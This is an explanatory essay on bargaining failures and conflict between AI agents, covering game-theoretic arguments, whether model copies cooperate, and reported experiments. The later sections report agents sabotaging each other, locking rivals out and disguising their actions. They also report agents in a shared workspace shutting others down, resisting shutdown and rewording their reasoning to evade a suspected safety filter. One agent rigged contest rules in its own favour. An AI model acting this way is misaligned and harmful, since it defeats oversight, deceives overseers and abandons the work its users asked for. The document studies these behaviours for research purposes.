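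People's standards of fairness vary between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Torges cites research in which Western university students' average offers were usually 42 to 48 per cent, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. AI systems trained separately by different companies might also learn different standards. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture, but Torges considers this weak evidence because the players may simply have distrusted strangers.

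### Commitment races and fallbacks

If A can commit first to demanding 60 units and B can see that it has done so, B settles for 40 and there is no fight. But B would also like to go first, so both have a reason to commit as early as possible. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, they can end up with 30 units each. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem.

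The race to commit first rewards agents for acting before they have thought things through. If A spends an hour studying the dispute, it may find that B has already committed to demanding 60. A might even do better if B knew that A would never look at B's commitments, because B would then gain nothing by making them early. Greater intelligence does not clearly solve the problem. An agent that predicts its rival well may have an incentive to yield to a commitment the rival has not made yet, which gives the agent a reason to commit even earlier.

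Clifton suggests that agents could reduce the danger by attaching fallbacks to their commitments. Agent A could commit to demanding 60 units unless this clashes with agent B's commitment, in which case they would bargain in a second round. A third round could deal with clashes in the second, and so on. Another possible failsafe is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off however the bargaining turns out.

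If the second round always ends in an equal split, the fallback works well, because both agents demand 60, their demands clash, and each gets 50. But suppose that 40 per cent of second rounds end in a fight. A clash is then worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 units on average, more than the 40 an agent gets by yielding. Both agents now demand 60 every time, so they fight in 40 per cent of their encounters. Without the fallback, in the equilibrium where each demanded 60 half of the time, they fought in 25 per cent. An unreliable fallback can therefore make conflict more common, because it makes tough demands less risky.

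Clifton has a similar worry about the ability to make commitments. Perfect commitment and disclosure might eliminate some causes of conflict, but a small improvement could worsen conflict by encouraging agents to threaten each other more often. He reports that some of his colleagues' internal modelling supports this.

Torges also doubts that agents can always solve the problem with a second round of bargaining. They would first have to agree on how that round will work, and each would prefer a method that gives it more. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to find a standard that both sides can accept, but training is not guaranteed to produce such systems.

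Torges therefore thinks that developers are better placed to deal with the problem in advance. They could agree on compatible bargaining methods or build a single joint system, which seems better to Torges from an altruistic perspective. Developers would probably not know which arrangement would favour them, so they would have less to argue about than the systems would. But developers in a close race may have to fix their designs before they see what their competitors have chosen, which brings back the original problem.

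### Preferences that favour conflict

So far, each agent has cared only about its own units and has been indifferent to risk. Agents with other preferences may find fighting more attractive.

A spiteful agent values harm to its rival. Suppose that A and B each count a unit lost by the other as half a unit gained. A now sees the damage that a fight would do to B as a benefit, so it needs about 57 units instead of 50 to prefer a deal. Likewise, B will let A have at most about 63 units instead of 70. The settlement range shrinks from 20 units to about 7. If each agent cares as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, the only division acceptable to both gives A exactly 60 units, and with any more spite there is none.

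An appetite for risk can also remove the settlement range. Suppose that doubling A's share makes it four times as valuable to A, as might happen if A's task is to win a contest and a middling result is worth little. The whole pool is still worth 100 to A, and A still loses 10 by fighting, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. But a certain 50 units is now worth only 25 to A, and A would need about 71 units to match the value of fighting. B will not let A have more than 70, so they fight.

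Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept anything other than their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would act as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to commit. Clifton cites a 2003 model by Abreu and Sethi in which some stubborn bargainers survive in an evolving population because being more rational carries a penalty.

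When these preferences are extreme, the agents fight without any bargaining failure, because there was no agreement they both preferred to fighting. Their principals may still regard the fight as a terrible waste. Clifton thinks such cases are unlikely. Milder preferences of this kind may matter more, because they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes hidden information and broken promises more dangerous.

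Developers might create these preferences by accident, for example by selecting agents for how well they do relative to their opponents. Agents might also learn them from people. Human negotiators often miss deals that would benefit both sides because they assume one side's gain must be the other's loss. An AI system that infers people's goals from their behaviour could mistake this error for spite.

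### Whether the power to do damage comes first

Clifton warns that agents may be able to start a destructive conflict before they have the tools to avoid one. For example, disabling a rival's servers might be much easier than understanding its neural network. Clifton thinks this is most plausible early in a slow transition to advanced AI with several competing systems.

An agent might not build a more transparent successor, even if it knew how and doing so would make agreements easier to keep. Suppose that building one would take A a month, and that B would use the month to become stronger, cutting A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. The successor could then get at most 40 units from a settlement, while A could have got 50 on average by fighting at the start.

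Some agents might never become fully transparent. Clifton imagines complex AI civilisations in the far future whose willingness to fight depends on so many factors that others could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations. Even then, it may be hard to check that the information is genuine.

A good reply to the timing argument is that early agents should also be the easiest for people to control. As long as a platform's owner can enforce agreements between agents, the agents have less need to read each other's weights. This is reassuring about agents that work for one company, but much less so about agents that work for rival states, which have no common owner to stop them from fighting.

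More destructive weapons might also make agents more cautious. In the game with demands of 60 and 40, if a fight cost each side 45 units instead of 20, fighting would be worth only 5 units, and an agent would demand 60 only if it was at least 78 per cent sure the other would yield. Fights would probably become rarer, but each would do more damage. That may be worthwhile over many small disputes, but not if a single fight could be catastrophic.

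### Whether aligning each agent is enough

In all three worked examples, the agents could be perfectly aligned with their principals, and none disobeyed or misunderstood its instructions. In one, A demanded 90 units because this gave its principal 4 more on average. In another, A attacked before B's upgrade because waiting would have left its principal with less. In the third, A demanded 60 because it expected B to yield.

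Torges uses the Cuban missile crisis to make this argument. The American and Soviet governments were both aligned with human values in the broad sense that each would have considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe. They still came close to a war so destructive that both would probably have preferred surrendering to fighting it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last part of the series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, considers when aligned agents might cause a catastrophe even if they consult their principals before doing anything drastic. It focuses on conflicts that the principals would not endorse if they thought the matter through. For aligned agents to start one, an agent must either lack some skill it needs to cooperate or misunderstand what its principal wants, and consulting the principal must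 fail to correct the problem.

Consultation could fail for several reasons. The dispute might unfold in seconds, or the agent might already have made a commitment that it can't withdraw. The principal might rely on the agent's advice and approve a bad plan. Principals who want to win may be reluctant to make their agents wait for permission if a rival's agents can act at once. A principal who cares only about getting more computing time may agree that A should risk a fight by demanding 90.

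Aligned agents might also help people find better ways of avoiding conflict, and they could do this research much faster than people can now, which is a strong reason to leave some of the work until later. But the agents' help would come too late if they or their principals had already made commitments they could not undo. Clifton therefore proposes a manual for people who oversee early AI systems, explaining which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. The aim is to avoid irreversible mistakes while people and their agents work out how to bargain, rather than to solve every problem in bargaining theory.

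A more promising reply is to change what the agents are aligned with. Suppose that each agent counts a unit for the other side as worth half a unit for its own. This makes a large difference in all four versions of the dispute:

- In the original dispute, the settlement range grows from 20 units to 60 and runs from 30 to 90.
- When B's cost of fighting is hidden, even a low-cost B accepts a demand for 90. At 60 per cent A makes that demand, and there is no fight. A would risk asking for all 100 only if it was more than about 86 per cent sure that the cost was high.
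- When B is about to get stronger, A values a fight today at 50 + 15 = 65. B will let A have up to 60 units next week, a deal that A values at 60 + 20 = 80. A is willing to wait if it expects to get more than 30 units.
- When each agent must demand 60 or 40, it demands 60 only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that the other will yield.

The argument that aligned agents can fight is therefore strongest for agents that serve one principal and give no weight to anyone else. But principals may not want a considerate agent to represent them in a dispute. If A is considerate and B is not, A will accept as little as 30 units rather than fight, when it would otherwise insist on at least 50. A developer that made its agents considerate could put its customers at a disadvantage unless other developers did the same. Developers would then face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma when deciding how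 much their agents should care about the other side.

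## The view that copies of one model are not rivals

Copies of one model start out with the same weights, so they might be considerate towards each other even if they are not towards everyone. Some writers expect groups of copied minds to behave more like the cells of one body than like rival states.

The argument predates today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, which are programs that mimic a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Anyone with the file and spare hardware could copy one. Shulman predicted that related copies would form superorganisms, groups whose members are each willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

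Suppose an emulation does its best work when fresh. Its owner could save it in that state, start a new copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. The owner could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Copies that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape, while members of a superorganism would cooperate.

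Competition would then spread the trait. If copying is cheap, people keep making copies until wages fall to roughly the cost of the hardware. A slightly more productive group can then outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that insist on surviving can no longer afford to run. Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

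Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy run by emulations. All the copies of one original human form a clan, and he expects them to trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Each clan would handle finance, legal liability and wage negotiations as a unit. Clans would also steer their members away from arguing or competing with each other, which suggests that copies could become rivals without such steering.

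Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes one source of rivalry in a chapter on worlds where no single agent takes over. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of that chapter, minds that receive resources from a common pool when they are created will probably multiply until resources run short, because selection favours those that reproduce most. Requiring parents to provide the resources for their own copies would avoid this. The group's next summary, *Superintelligence 18*, adds that AI minds might be selected for liking a life of servitude. Even if they were, they could still run out of hardware.

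The members of a superorganism may also cooperate with each other but not with outsiders. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by losing 90 per cent of its own population. This would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace its lost members with new copies on captured hardware, so it might regard the losses as no worse than routine deletion. But Shulman also thinks two superorganisms could enforce a treaty through inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would keep them from carrying secrets home.

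This argument is stronger for language models than for emulations in one way and weaker in another. Developers already start and stop instances of language models as tasks require, so developers may not have to overcome a person's wish to go on living. But an instance takes many of its aims from instructions, which can come from anyone, whereas copies of an emulation inherit the aims of one person.

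The claim that copies are not rivals can mean that they want the same things, that they make the same choices, or that they would accept the same rules before learning their tasks. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

Suppose that A and B, the two agents disputing 100 units of computing, are copies that both want a vaccine found as soon as possible and don't care which of them finds it. They have no reason to fight over the computing, since both want it to go wherever it is most useful. If each instead wants to finish its own principal's job, they have the same dispute as before, and their identical weights don't change the settlement range.

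A single mind can have some goals that its copies would share and others that could make them rivals. If someone copied an emulated parent, both copies would want their child to be happy, but each might also want to be the one who raises the child.

Sharing a goal about the world removes most motives for conflict. B has no reason to exaggerate its strength, because winning a larger share from A would not advance the goal. Neither copy gains by breaking a promise. They can still disagree about the best way to find a vaccine, or duplicate each other's work. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, Hanson notes that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate quite poorly.

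Shulman also explains how copies with shared goals could arise from a mind that cares only about its own future. Suppose A is about to be replaced by two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. B will have a chance to give up 1 unit so that C gains 3. A would count this as a net gain of 2 units, but a selfish B would refuse. A therefore has a reason to change its character before copying, so that B and C will each care equally about both copies.

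This depends on A regarding both copies as its own future. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As Shulman points out, the question was about a person's successor, not about how two copies of the same original should regard each other.

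The developer of a language model is in something like A's position. It could train the model to give equal weight to the goals of every copy, whatever each copy's instructions. But it may not want to, since customers are paying for agents that work for them.

### Choosing alike

Copies with opposed goals might still cooperate if they tend to make the same choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma introduced earlier, matching choices give each player 3 points or 1, and a lone defector gets 5 to the other's 0. Let *s* be the probability that B's choice matches A's, whichever choice A makes. A can then expect:

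- from cooperating: 3*s* + 0(1 − *s*) = 3*s*
- from defecting: 1*s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 − 4*s*

Cooperating is better if 3*s* is more than 5 − 4*s*, which is true when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, cooperating is worth 2.7 points and defecting 1.4. At 60 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right calculation. It is right under evidential decision theory, in which an agent should judge each option by how well it can expect to do, given that it has chosen that option. If A and B reason alike, A's decision to cooperate is evidence that B is cooperating too.

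Causal decision theory counts only what A's choice causes. A can't affect B's choice, so A should treat the probability that B cooperates as fixed. If that probability is *p*, A can expect 3*p* points from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *p* points, whatever *p* is. A should therefore defect even against an exact copy, although it should expect the copy to defect too.

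The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought to philosophers' attention in 1969. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. It has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. People who take only the closed box usually end up richer. But the contents are already fixed when you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one.

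Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that philosophers have often treated this kind of evidential reasoning as a curiosity with little relevance to people. It matters more for AI agents, which may use the same module to make their decisions. When two runs of one program receive the same input, it is hard to see how one could cooperate while the other defects. Functional decision theory holds that such choices may be logically linked, not merely correlated.

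However, how often two agents have agreed in the past can be a misleading estimate of *s*. Suppose that A and B each defect 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other. They will make the same choice in 82 per cent of games, which is well above 71. But if A cooperates, B still has only a 10 per cent chance of cooperating, so A can expect 0.3 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. Similarly, even if two models give the same answers to 95 per cent of test questions, one model's choice in a particular dispute may be little evidence of the other's.

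Kundu and colleagues developed a measure of similarity that avoids this confusion. Both agents start from a common strategy, and *b* is the probability that if one switches to another strategy, the other switches too. Suppose both cooperate, and A considers defecting slightly more often. A gains 2 points from each extra defection, but B matches it with probability *b*, and A loses 3 points each time B does. Full cooperation is therefore stable in this game if *b* is at least two thirds.

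They proved that exact copies, with a *b* of 1, must play whichever common strategy is best for everyone. But exact copies are rare in practice, because they need the same model, weight compression, surrounding software and prompt. With imperfect copies, the possible loss grows with the size of the group. If *b* is 0.95, two agents can fall short of the best common strategy by at most 5 per cent of the range of payoffs, and ten agents by at most 37 per cent.

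### Policies that respond to similarity

Principals can benefit from similarity between their agents without settling which decision theory is right. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies a game in which each of two principals submits a policy to play on its behalf. Before acting, each policy receives a number indicating how different the two policies are. The number might come from a trusted mediator or from evidence that both policies were generated from the same code.

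One example in the paper uses a milder Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5. Each policy cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than its threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, there is no gap, so the measured difference never exceeds 1 and both policies always cooperate.

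Now suppose that A's principal lowers its threshold to 0.8 to get away with some defections:

1. The gap between the policies is now 0.2.
2. A cooperates if 0.2 plus the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 60 per cent of the time.
3. B cooperates if 0.2 plus the noise is at most 1, which happens 80 per cent of the time.
4. A gains 0.4 points on average from its own defections and loses 0.6 from B's, so its score falls from 3 to 2.8.

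Even a principal that accepts causal decision theory should leave the threshold at 1, because lowering it causes B to defect more often. With the original 5 points for a lone defection, however, the same change would raise A's score to 3.12, because B's defections increase only half as fast as A's, which is too slow to deter A at that payoff.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable measure of how much the players differ can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Agents that can read each other's full source code can achieve the same outcomes. The measure is a single number, which is much easier to provide than a model's weights, but both sides must have good reason to trust it.

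Similarity may also make it easier to choose among equilibria. They showed that in some symmetric games, including the milder Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. This holds only if the similarity measure meets certain conditions, such as treating both players alike and never rating a different policy as more similar than a copy. The result would rule out many of the lopsided equilibria that agents can reach by reading each other's code.

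They then used a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. Without special preparation, networks that took turns improving their own scores generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents. In 26 of these, the networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. They averaged about −2.8 points, where mutual defection gives −5 and full cooperation gives −1.

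The networks cooperated almost fully by the end of their preparation, but they partly unlearned this when each went back to improving its own score. So similar agents can learn to cooperate, but training them separately for individual success may make them cooperate less. Some language models cooperate more as a reported similarity score rises, while others ignore the score.

### Choosing a rule before knowing the task

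Copies that neither share goals nor choose alike may still have reason to agree on a rule before they learn their tasks. Suppose that three copies will compete for a prize worth 1, and that each would lose 0.2 by fighting. None of them knows which position it will occupy, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning a fight. Fighting is therefore worth 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.13, to each copy, while drawing lots is worth 1/3. All three should prefer to draw lots, which avoids a combined loss of 0.6.

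This argument also works under causal decision theory, since the copies are choosing a rule for everyone. It runs into difficulty once they learn their tasks. Suppose one copy learns it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight, while the other two have 15 per cent each. Fighting is now worth 0.5 to the strong copy, so it would rather fight than accept a one-in-three chance of the prize.

A lottery weighted by strength would still leave all three copies better off than a fight, as in the dispute over computing. But the weaker copies may insist on the original rule, and then the copies are again arguing over which standard is fair.

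The strong copy will keep the original rule only if it is bound by it or reasons as if it were still choosing for all three positions. Correlated choice gives limited help here. The strong copy's decision is good evidence about what other copies would do in its position, but the two weaker copies face a different decision.

*Shulman On Superorgs* describes a bargain that an emulation could make before it is copied, under which each copy would start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. Hanson thinks that agreements like this, along with ordinary property rights and trade, could provide most of the benefits Shulman expects from superorganisms. The copies would not need to be devoted to one another, but someone would have to enforce the agreement.

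A developer can also train a rule into a model before anyone assigns the model's instances to tasks. If every customer were equally likely to be on the strong side of a dispute, they should all prefer a model that draws lots. But some customers can predict which side they will be on. A company that always buys more computing than its rivals might expect to win most fights, and could prefer a model that uses that advantage.

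### When copies must choose differently

Similarity hurts agents when they need to do different things. Suppose two copies need the same slot on a server. The job runs only if exactly one of them takes the slot, because their requests collide if both try and the slot stays empty if both hold back. Copies that always make the same choice will therefore never get the job to run.

They can do better by acting at random. If two copies each flip a coin independently to decide whether to try, exactly one will try half the time, and no other shared probability does better. The odds get worse with more copies. If ten copies each try with probability one tenth, exactly one will try about 39 per cent of the time. If the slot stays available, two copies can keep flipping coins until only one tries, which takes two rounds on average.

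A better solution is to find a difference that both copies can see. If they have process numbers, they can follow the rule that the lower number goes first. They could also use one public coin toss to decide which copy gets the slot. Both copies then follow the same rule but act differently from each other.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, without such a difference, knowing that they are identical does not help copies break the tie, and several small language models did very badly in games of this kind. Copies that care only about the slot being filled agree on what a good outcome is. But if each wants the slot for its own principal, they must also agree on who gets it, and the copy with the higher process number may object to the rule.

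### What pulls copies apart

Copies begin to differ as soon as they start work. One may have read a contract the other has never seen, or kept notes from months of dealing with a difficult rival. Even if their weights stay the same, these differences in context and memory can lead them to choose differently. Further training changes the weights themselves, so they are no longer strictly copies.

Training could also make an agent less generous to its former copies. Suppose that it gives up 1 unit so that another gains 3, but its training rewards it only for its own results. Giving up the unit lowers its reward, and the other's gain does not raise it. Over time, training will tend to remove the behaviour, even though the group as a whole benefits from it. A developer that controls the training of both agents could prevent this by rewarding them for their joint results.

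Shulman's solution is to delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it from the same saved state, so that its values have little time to change. Hanson objects that this would greatly reduce innovation, because the copies could not keep what they learned on the job. There may be no easy way to combine what different copies have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

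Hanson also doubts that an agent's values are stored separately from the rest of its mind, where a developer could easily hold them fixed while everything else changes. If parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. He notes that organisms and firms often maintain strong loyalty on a small scale but have much less success across an entire species or nation. He accepts that copies trained for the same work would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but he objects to the idea that this would extend to civilisation as a whole.

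Copies that remain almost identical may still be rivals if they are loyal to different principals. Suppose one instance is buying a plane ticket for a family and another is selling it for the airline. If the buyer accepts a higher fare because it cares about the seller's success, the family pays more for the same ticket. Hanson expects a similar problem with clans of emulations, whose members might favour one another over the firms and cities they work for. He therefore thinks an economy of emulations would need strong policies against clan nepotism.

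Developers whose models represent both sides of a deal have the same reason to discourage favouritism. They could train an agent to treat a copy of itself like any other counterparty. But this would remove any extra restraint that copies might have shown each other in a dispute over a server.

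## What happens when agents with incompatible tasks meet

Anthropic directly tested whether copies of Claude with incompatible tasks settle or fight, and found that three instances sabotaged one another's work. It published the experiment on 13 August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. The researchers set up a Python backend, the part of an online service that users never see, on one virtual machine (a simulated computer). They then started three instances of the same model on separate machines and told each to move the backend to a different programming language. None of the instances knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

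Nobody had instructed the agents to harm anyone, but agents on every model quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's work, tried to shut one another out and disguised what they were doing. Their attacks grew more aggressive over time. This was conflict in the narrow sense because the agents attacked each other, whereas the agents that flooded the job queue had only got in each other's way.

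Their mistake is understandable, because an agent whose work has been undone sees much the same thing whether a saboteur did it or a colleague with different orders. Fearon's account of hidden information doesn't quite fit, because it concerns parties that gain by misleading each other. These agents had no obvious reason to hide their instructions, and a short message might have cleared up the misunderstanding. Their tasks would still have conflicted, but they could have taken the dispute to the people who gave the orders.

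### Force, passivity and truce

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** an agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down.
- **Not settled:** the dispute was still going when time ran out.

Outcomes varied greatly by model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. With Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, most episodes settled within two hours.

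The agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. In many cases they left written apologies, removed their hostile code, explained the clash and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly" itself.

Fighting also stops if agents withdraw, but the agent least willing to give up then controls the backend. A developer that trained its model to withdraw from every fight would leave its customers exposed to anyone with a more stubborn agent.

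The 98 per cent figure covers only how the episodes ended. Agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively. In some episodes they undid the lockout and then reached a truce, and Anthropic's chart counts these as truces. This is reasonable when an agent can reverse a lockout within the hour, but the figure would be much less reassuring if the first move had permanently destroyed something.

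One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access. It recognised that this was "very aggressive" and might harm real colleagues, but it weighed that against an endless fight that would make the system unusable. Any of the three agents could have reasoned the same way, and the fastest would have won. This resembles Fearon's problem of first-strike advantage.

The newer models reached more truces, which supports the view that capable agents will settle. But they were also quicker to use force, and Anthropic concludes that agents that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating. The comparison can't establish whether greater capability helped, because the models differ in training as well as ability. Mythos 5 may have made peace because it reasoned better about the other agents, because its training made it more conciliatory, or both.

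Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that reasoning about others played some part. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups on the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The agents shared a goal and had nothing to gain from secrecy, so the weaker groups failed to use what their members knew even without the strategic motives studied in bargaining theory.

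### A contest with chosen rules

In several episodes, agents running on Mythos 5 reached an unusual settlement by proposing and holding a tournament to see which language performed best, with the winner taking over the backend.

A contest resembles Fearon's lottery for an indivisible prize, except that its rules can favour one side. In one episode, the agent that had to use the programming language Rust suggested an objective, measurable test that it expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal self-serving but principled and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the contest, lost and gave up the backend.

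They may have had good reason to accept even a lopsided contest. Suppose fighting is worth about 0.13 to each agent, as in the earlier example of three copies competing for a prize worth 1. Each agent would then prefer any contest that gives it more than a 13 per cent chance of winning. The Rust agent could bias the rules to give itself a chance of just under 73 per cent, and all three would still do better than if they fought.

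Torges warned that agents might argue over how to settle a conflict just as they argue over the prize. In these episodes the agents agreed on a method, and the losers kept their word although Anthropic describes no outside enforcement. The theory of unenforceable promises would predict less compliance from agents that cared only about finishing their own migration. Apparently these agents also gave some weight to a fair procedure, or to the agreement itself.

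The losing agents' users might be less pleased, because their agents abandoned their instructions over a contest the users had not approved. Asking a person to decide leaves the dispute with the people who have a stake in it, although they may take hours to answer. Anthropic treats this as a general trade-off in which agents that can resolve disputes without help are more useful but leave people with less control.

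### Agents that shared a workspace by mistake

Agents have also come into conflict when nobody intended it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a June report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a case that automated monitoring found in the company's own use of the model. Agents were working on mathematics problems, and faulty software sometimes started several of them in the same workspace, where they had to share files, tools and a limited allowance of requests. Many of them shut down other agents in their workspace and tried to avoid being shut down themselves.

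The agents' tasks were compatible, since one agent could solve its problem without stopping another from solving its own. They clashed over resources that they were never supposed to share. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reacting to particular words in their reasoning, so they started using different words. An agent that blames a filter has no reason to look for another agent to negotiate with, which may be why its ability to agree on a truce did not help.

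A single case shows that such fights can happen outside a planned experiment, but it gives almost no evidence of how often they do. Anthropic calls them "very rare" and the software "slightly broken". But most agents never meet a rival, so fights would be rare across all the work the company monitors even if agents usually fought when they met. To judge how likely a fight is when agents meet, we would need to know how often they shared a workspace without fighting.

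### Bargaining over a hidden fact

In most negotiation experiments the agents can only exchange messages and offers. They can't attack each other, so the worst they can do is fail to agree or agree to a bad deal.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied bargaining between a seller that could make a product for 30 a unit and a buyer that could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40, and the seller thought these equally likely. The buyer and seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. If they had no deal after ten rounds, both got nothing.

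In a mild version of Fearon's problem, a buyer that expects high demand can gain by pretending that demand is low, and a seller that suspects a bluff may refuse a good offer.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with copies of themselves in a total of 2,160 negotiations. They reached agreement in all but 24 (98.9 per cent). Their contracts captured about 95 per cent of the profit the two sides could have made together.

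However, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average to settle, while fully rational players would have taken 1.25. The 1.25 figure already allows for the buyer's secret, so the secret doesn't explain the extra rounds. The researchers had told the agents that a deal would lose value with every round, and on those terms the delay lost them between 21 and 34 per cent of the best possible joint profit. This is a stress test, not an estimate of real losses, because a round between AI agents takes only seconds.

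The agreement rate also overstates how well the weak models did. The cheapest or oldest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in about 19 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The middle tier did so in 0.6 per cent, and the best models never did. The best models also found more profitable contracts, though they took slightly more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75). On this evidence, capability helps agents avoid bad deals more than it helps them reach deals quickly.

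### What agents know about each other

If secrets make agreement harder, telling each agent about the other should help. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one game, a buyer and a seller haggled over a single item. In the "coarse" condition, they knew only whether some price would benefit them both. In the "full" condition, they also knew the item's exact value to the buyer and its exact cost to the seller.

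Agents often reached more agreements under full information, but the agreements were less equal. With a limit of four messages, agents running on GPT-5.1 agreed in 70 per cent of negotiations under coarse information and 93 per cent under full information. But a score for how evenly they split the gains, from 0 (one side gets everything) to 1 (an equal split), fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A 70 to 30 split would score 0.84, and a split of about 94 to 6 would score 0.24. Each condition had only 30 negotiations, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

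The agent that moved first usually took most of the gains. When the agents had time for only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers that started with full information kept 97 per cent of the gains. This is the take-it-or-leave-it problem described earlier. Longer talks helped many of the models. Claude Opus 5.5's score among its agreements rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 was an exception, as its sellers still took nearly 99 per cent at six messages if they had moved first, and 17 per cent if they had not.

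Knowing more about a rival can shrink the total gains from trade as well as skew how they are split. In one trading game, two agents held different goods and could exchange them in any quantities. When agents running on GPT-6 Sol learned each other's exact valuations instead of just their order of preference, their joint gains fell from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum. Each agent more often answered a good offer with one that was better for itself but reduced the joint gains. For agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, joint gains rose from 72 to 86 per cent because the extra detail helped them find better trades.

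These results partly support both the hopeful and the worried accounts of disclosure. Secrets prevent some deals, and revealing them can bring about agreement. But B had reason to fear that A would use what it learned to drive a harder bargain, as several of these models did. Clifton's proposal that agents agree in advance on how they will use the information would address this, and so would a trusted mediator. When Erdogan and colleagues gave the full information to a mediator that tried to maximise the total gain, and let the agents accept or reject its proposals, the outcomes were close to the best possible.

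### Demands that do not fit together

The same researchers ran an auction that failed in a worse way. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

Suppose an item costs a seller 30 and is worth 90 to a buyer. Any price between the two would benefit both. If the seller knows what the item is worth to the buyer, it may ask for 70, and if the buyer knows the seller's cost, it may offer 50. If neither gives way, they make no trade and lose the 60 they could have shared.

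With full information, Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 64 per cent of the possible gains, down from 95 per cent when they knew only the ranking of buyers' values and sellers' costs. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97 to 62 per cent. Both models matched nearly all the right buyers and sellers but then named prices that kept many of them from trading. The losses were most common where buyers and sellers had the largest gains to share. In those markets, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with full information, and the tenth, Claude Sonnet 5, completed the same number.

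This result fits the theory of incompatible commitments better than any of the other negotiation results. The agents knew all the facts about one another and could not retract their prices, yet they still clashed because each had to guess how far the other would concede. The result also supports the point that a wider settlement range leaves more to bargain over. When a buyer and a seller took turns over six messages, full information improved the results of seven of the ten models, which suggests that a chance to respond matters a great deal.

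Agents can fail to agree even when they have a chance to respond to each other. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two agents had to divide a simulated road, one on behalf of autonomous vehicles and the other on behalf of human drivers. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. For up to five rounds, each agent announced the share of the road it wanted. They reached a deal as soon as their claims totaled no more than the whole road.

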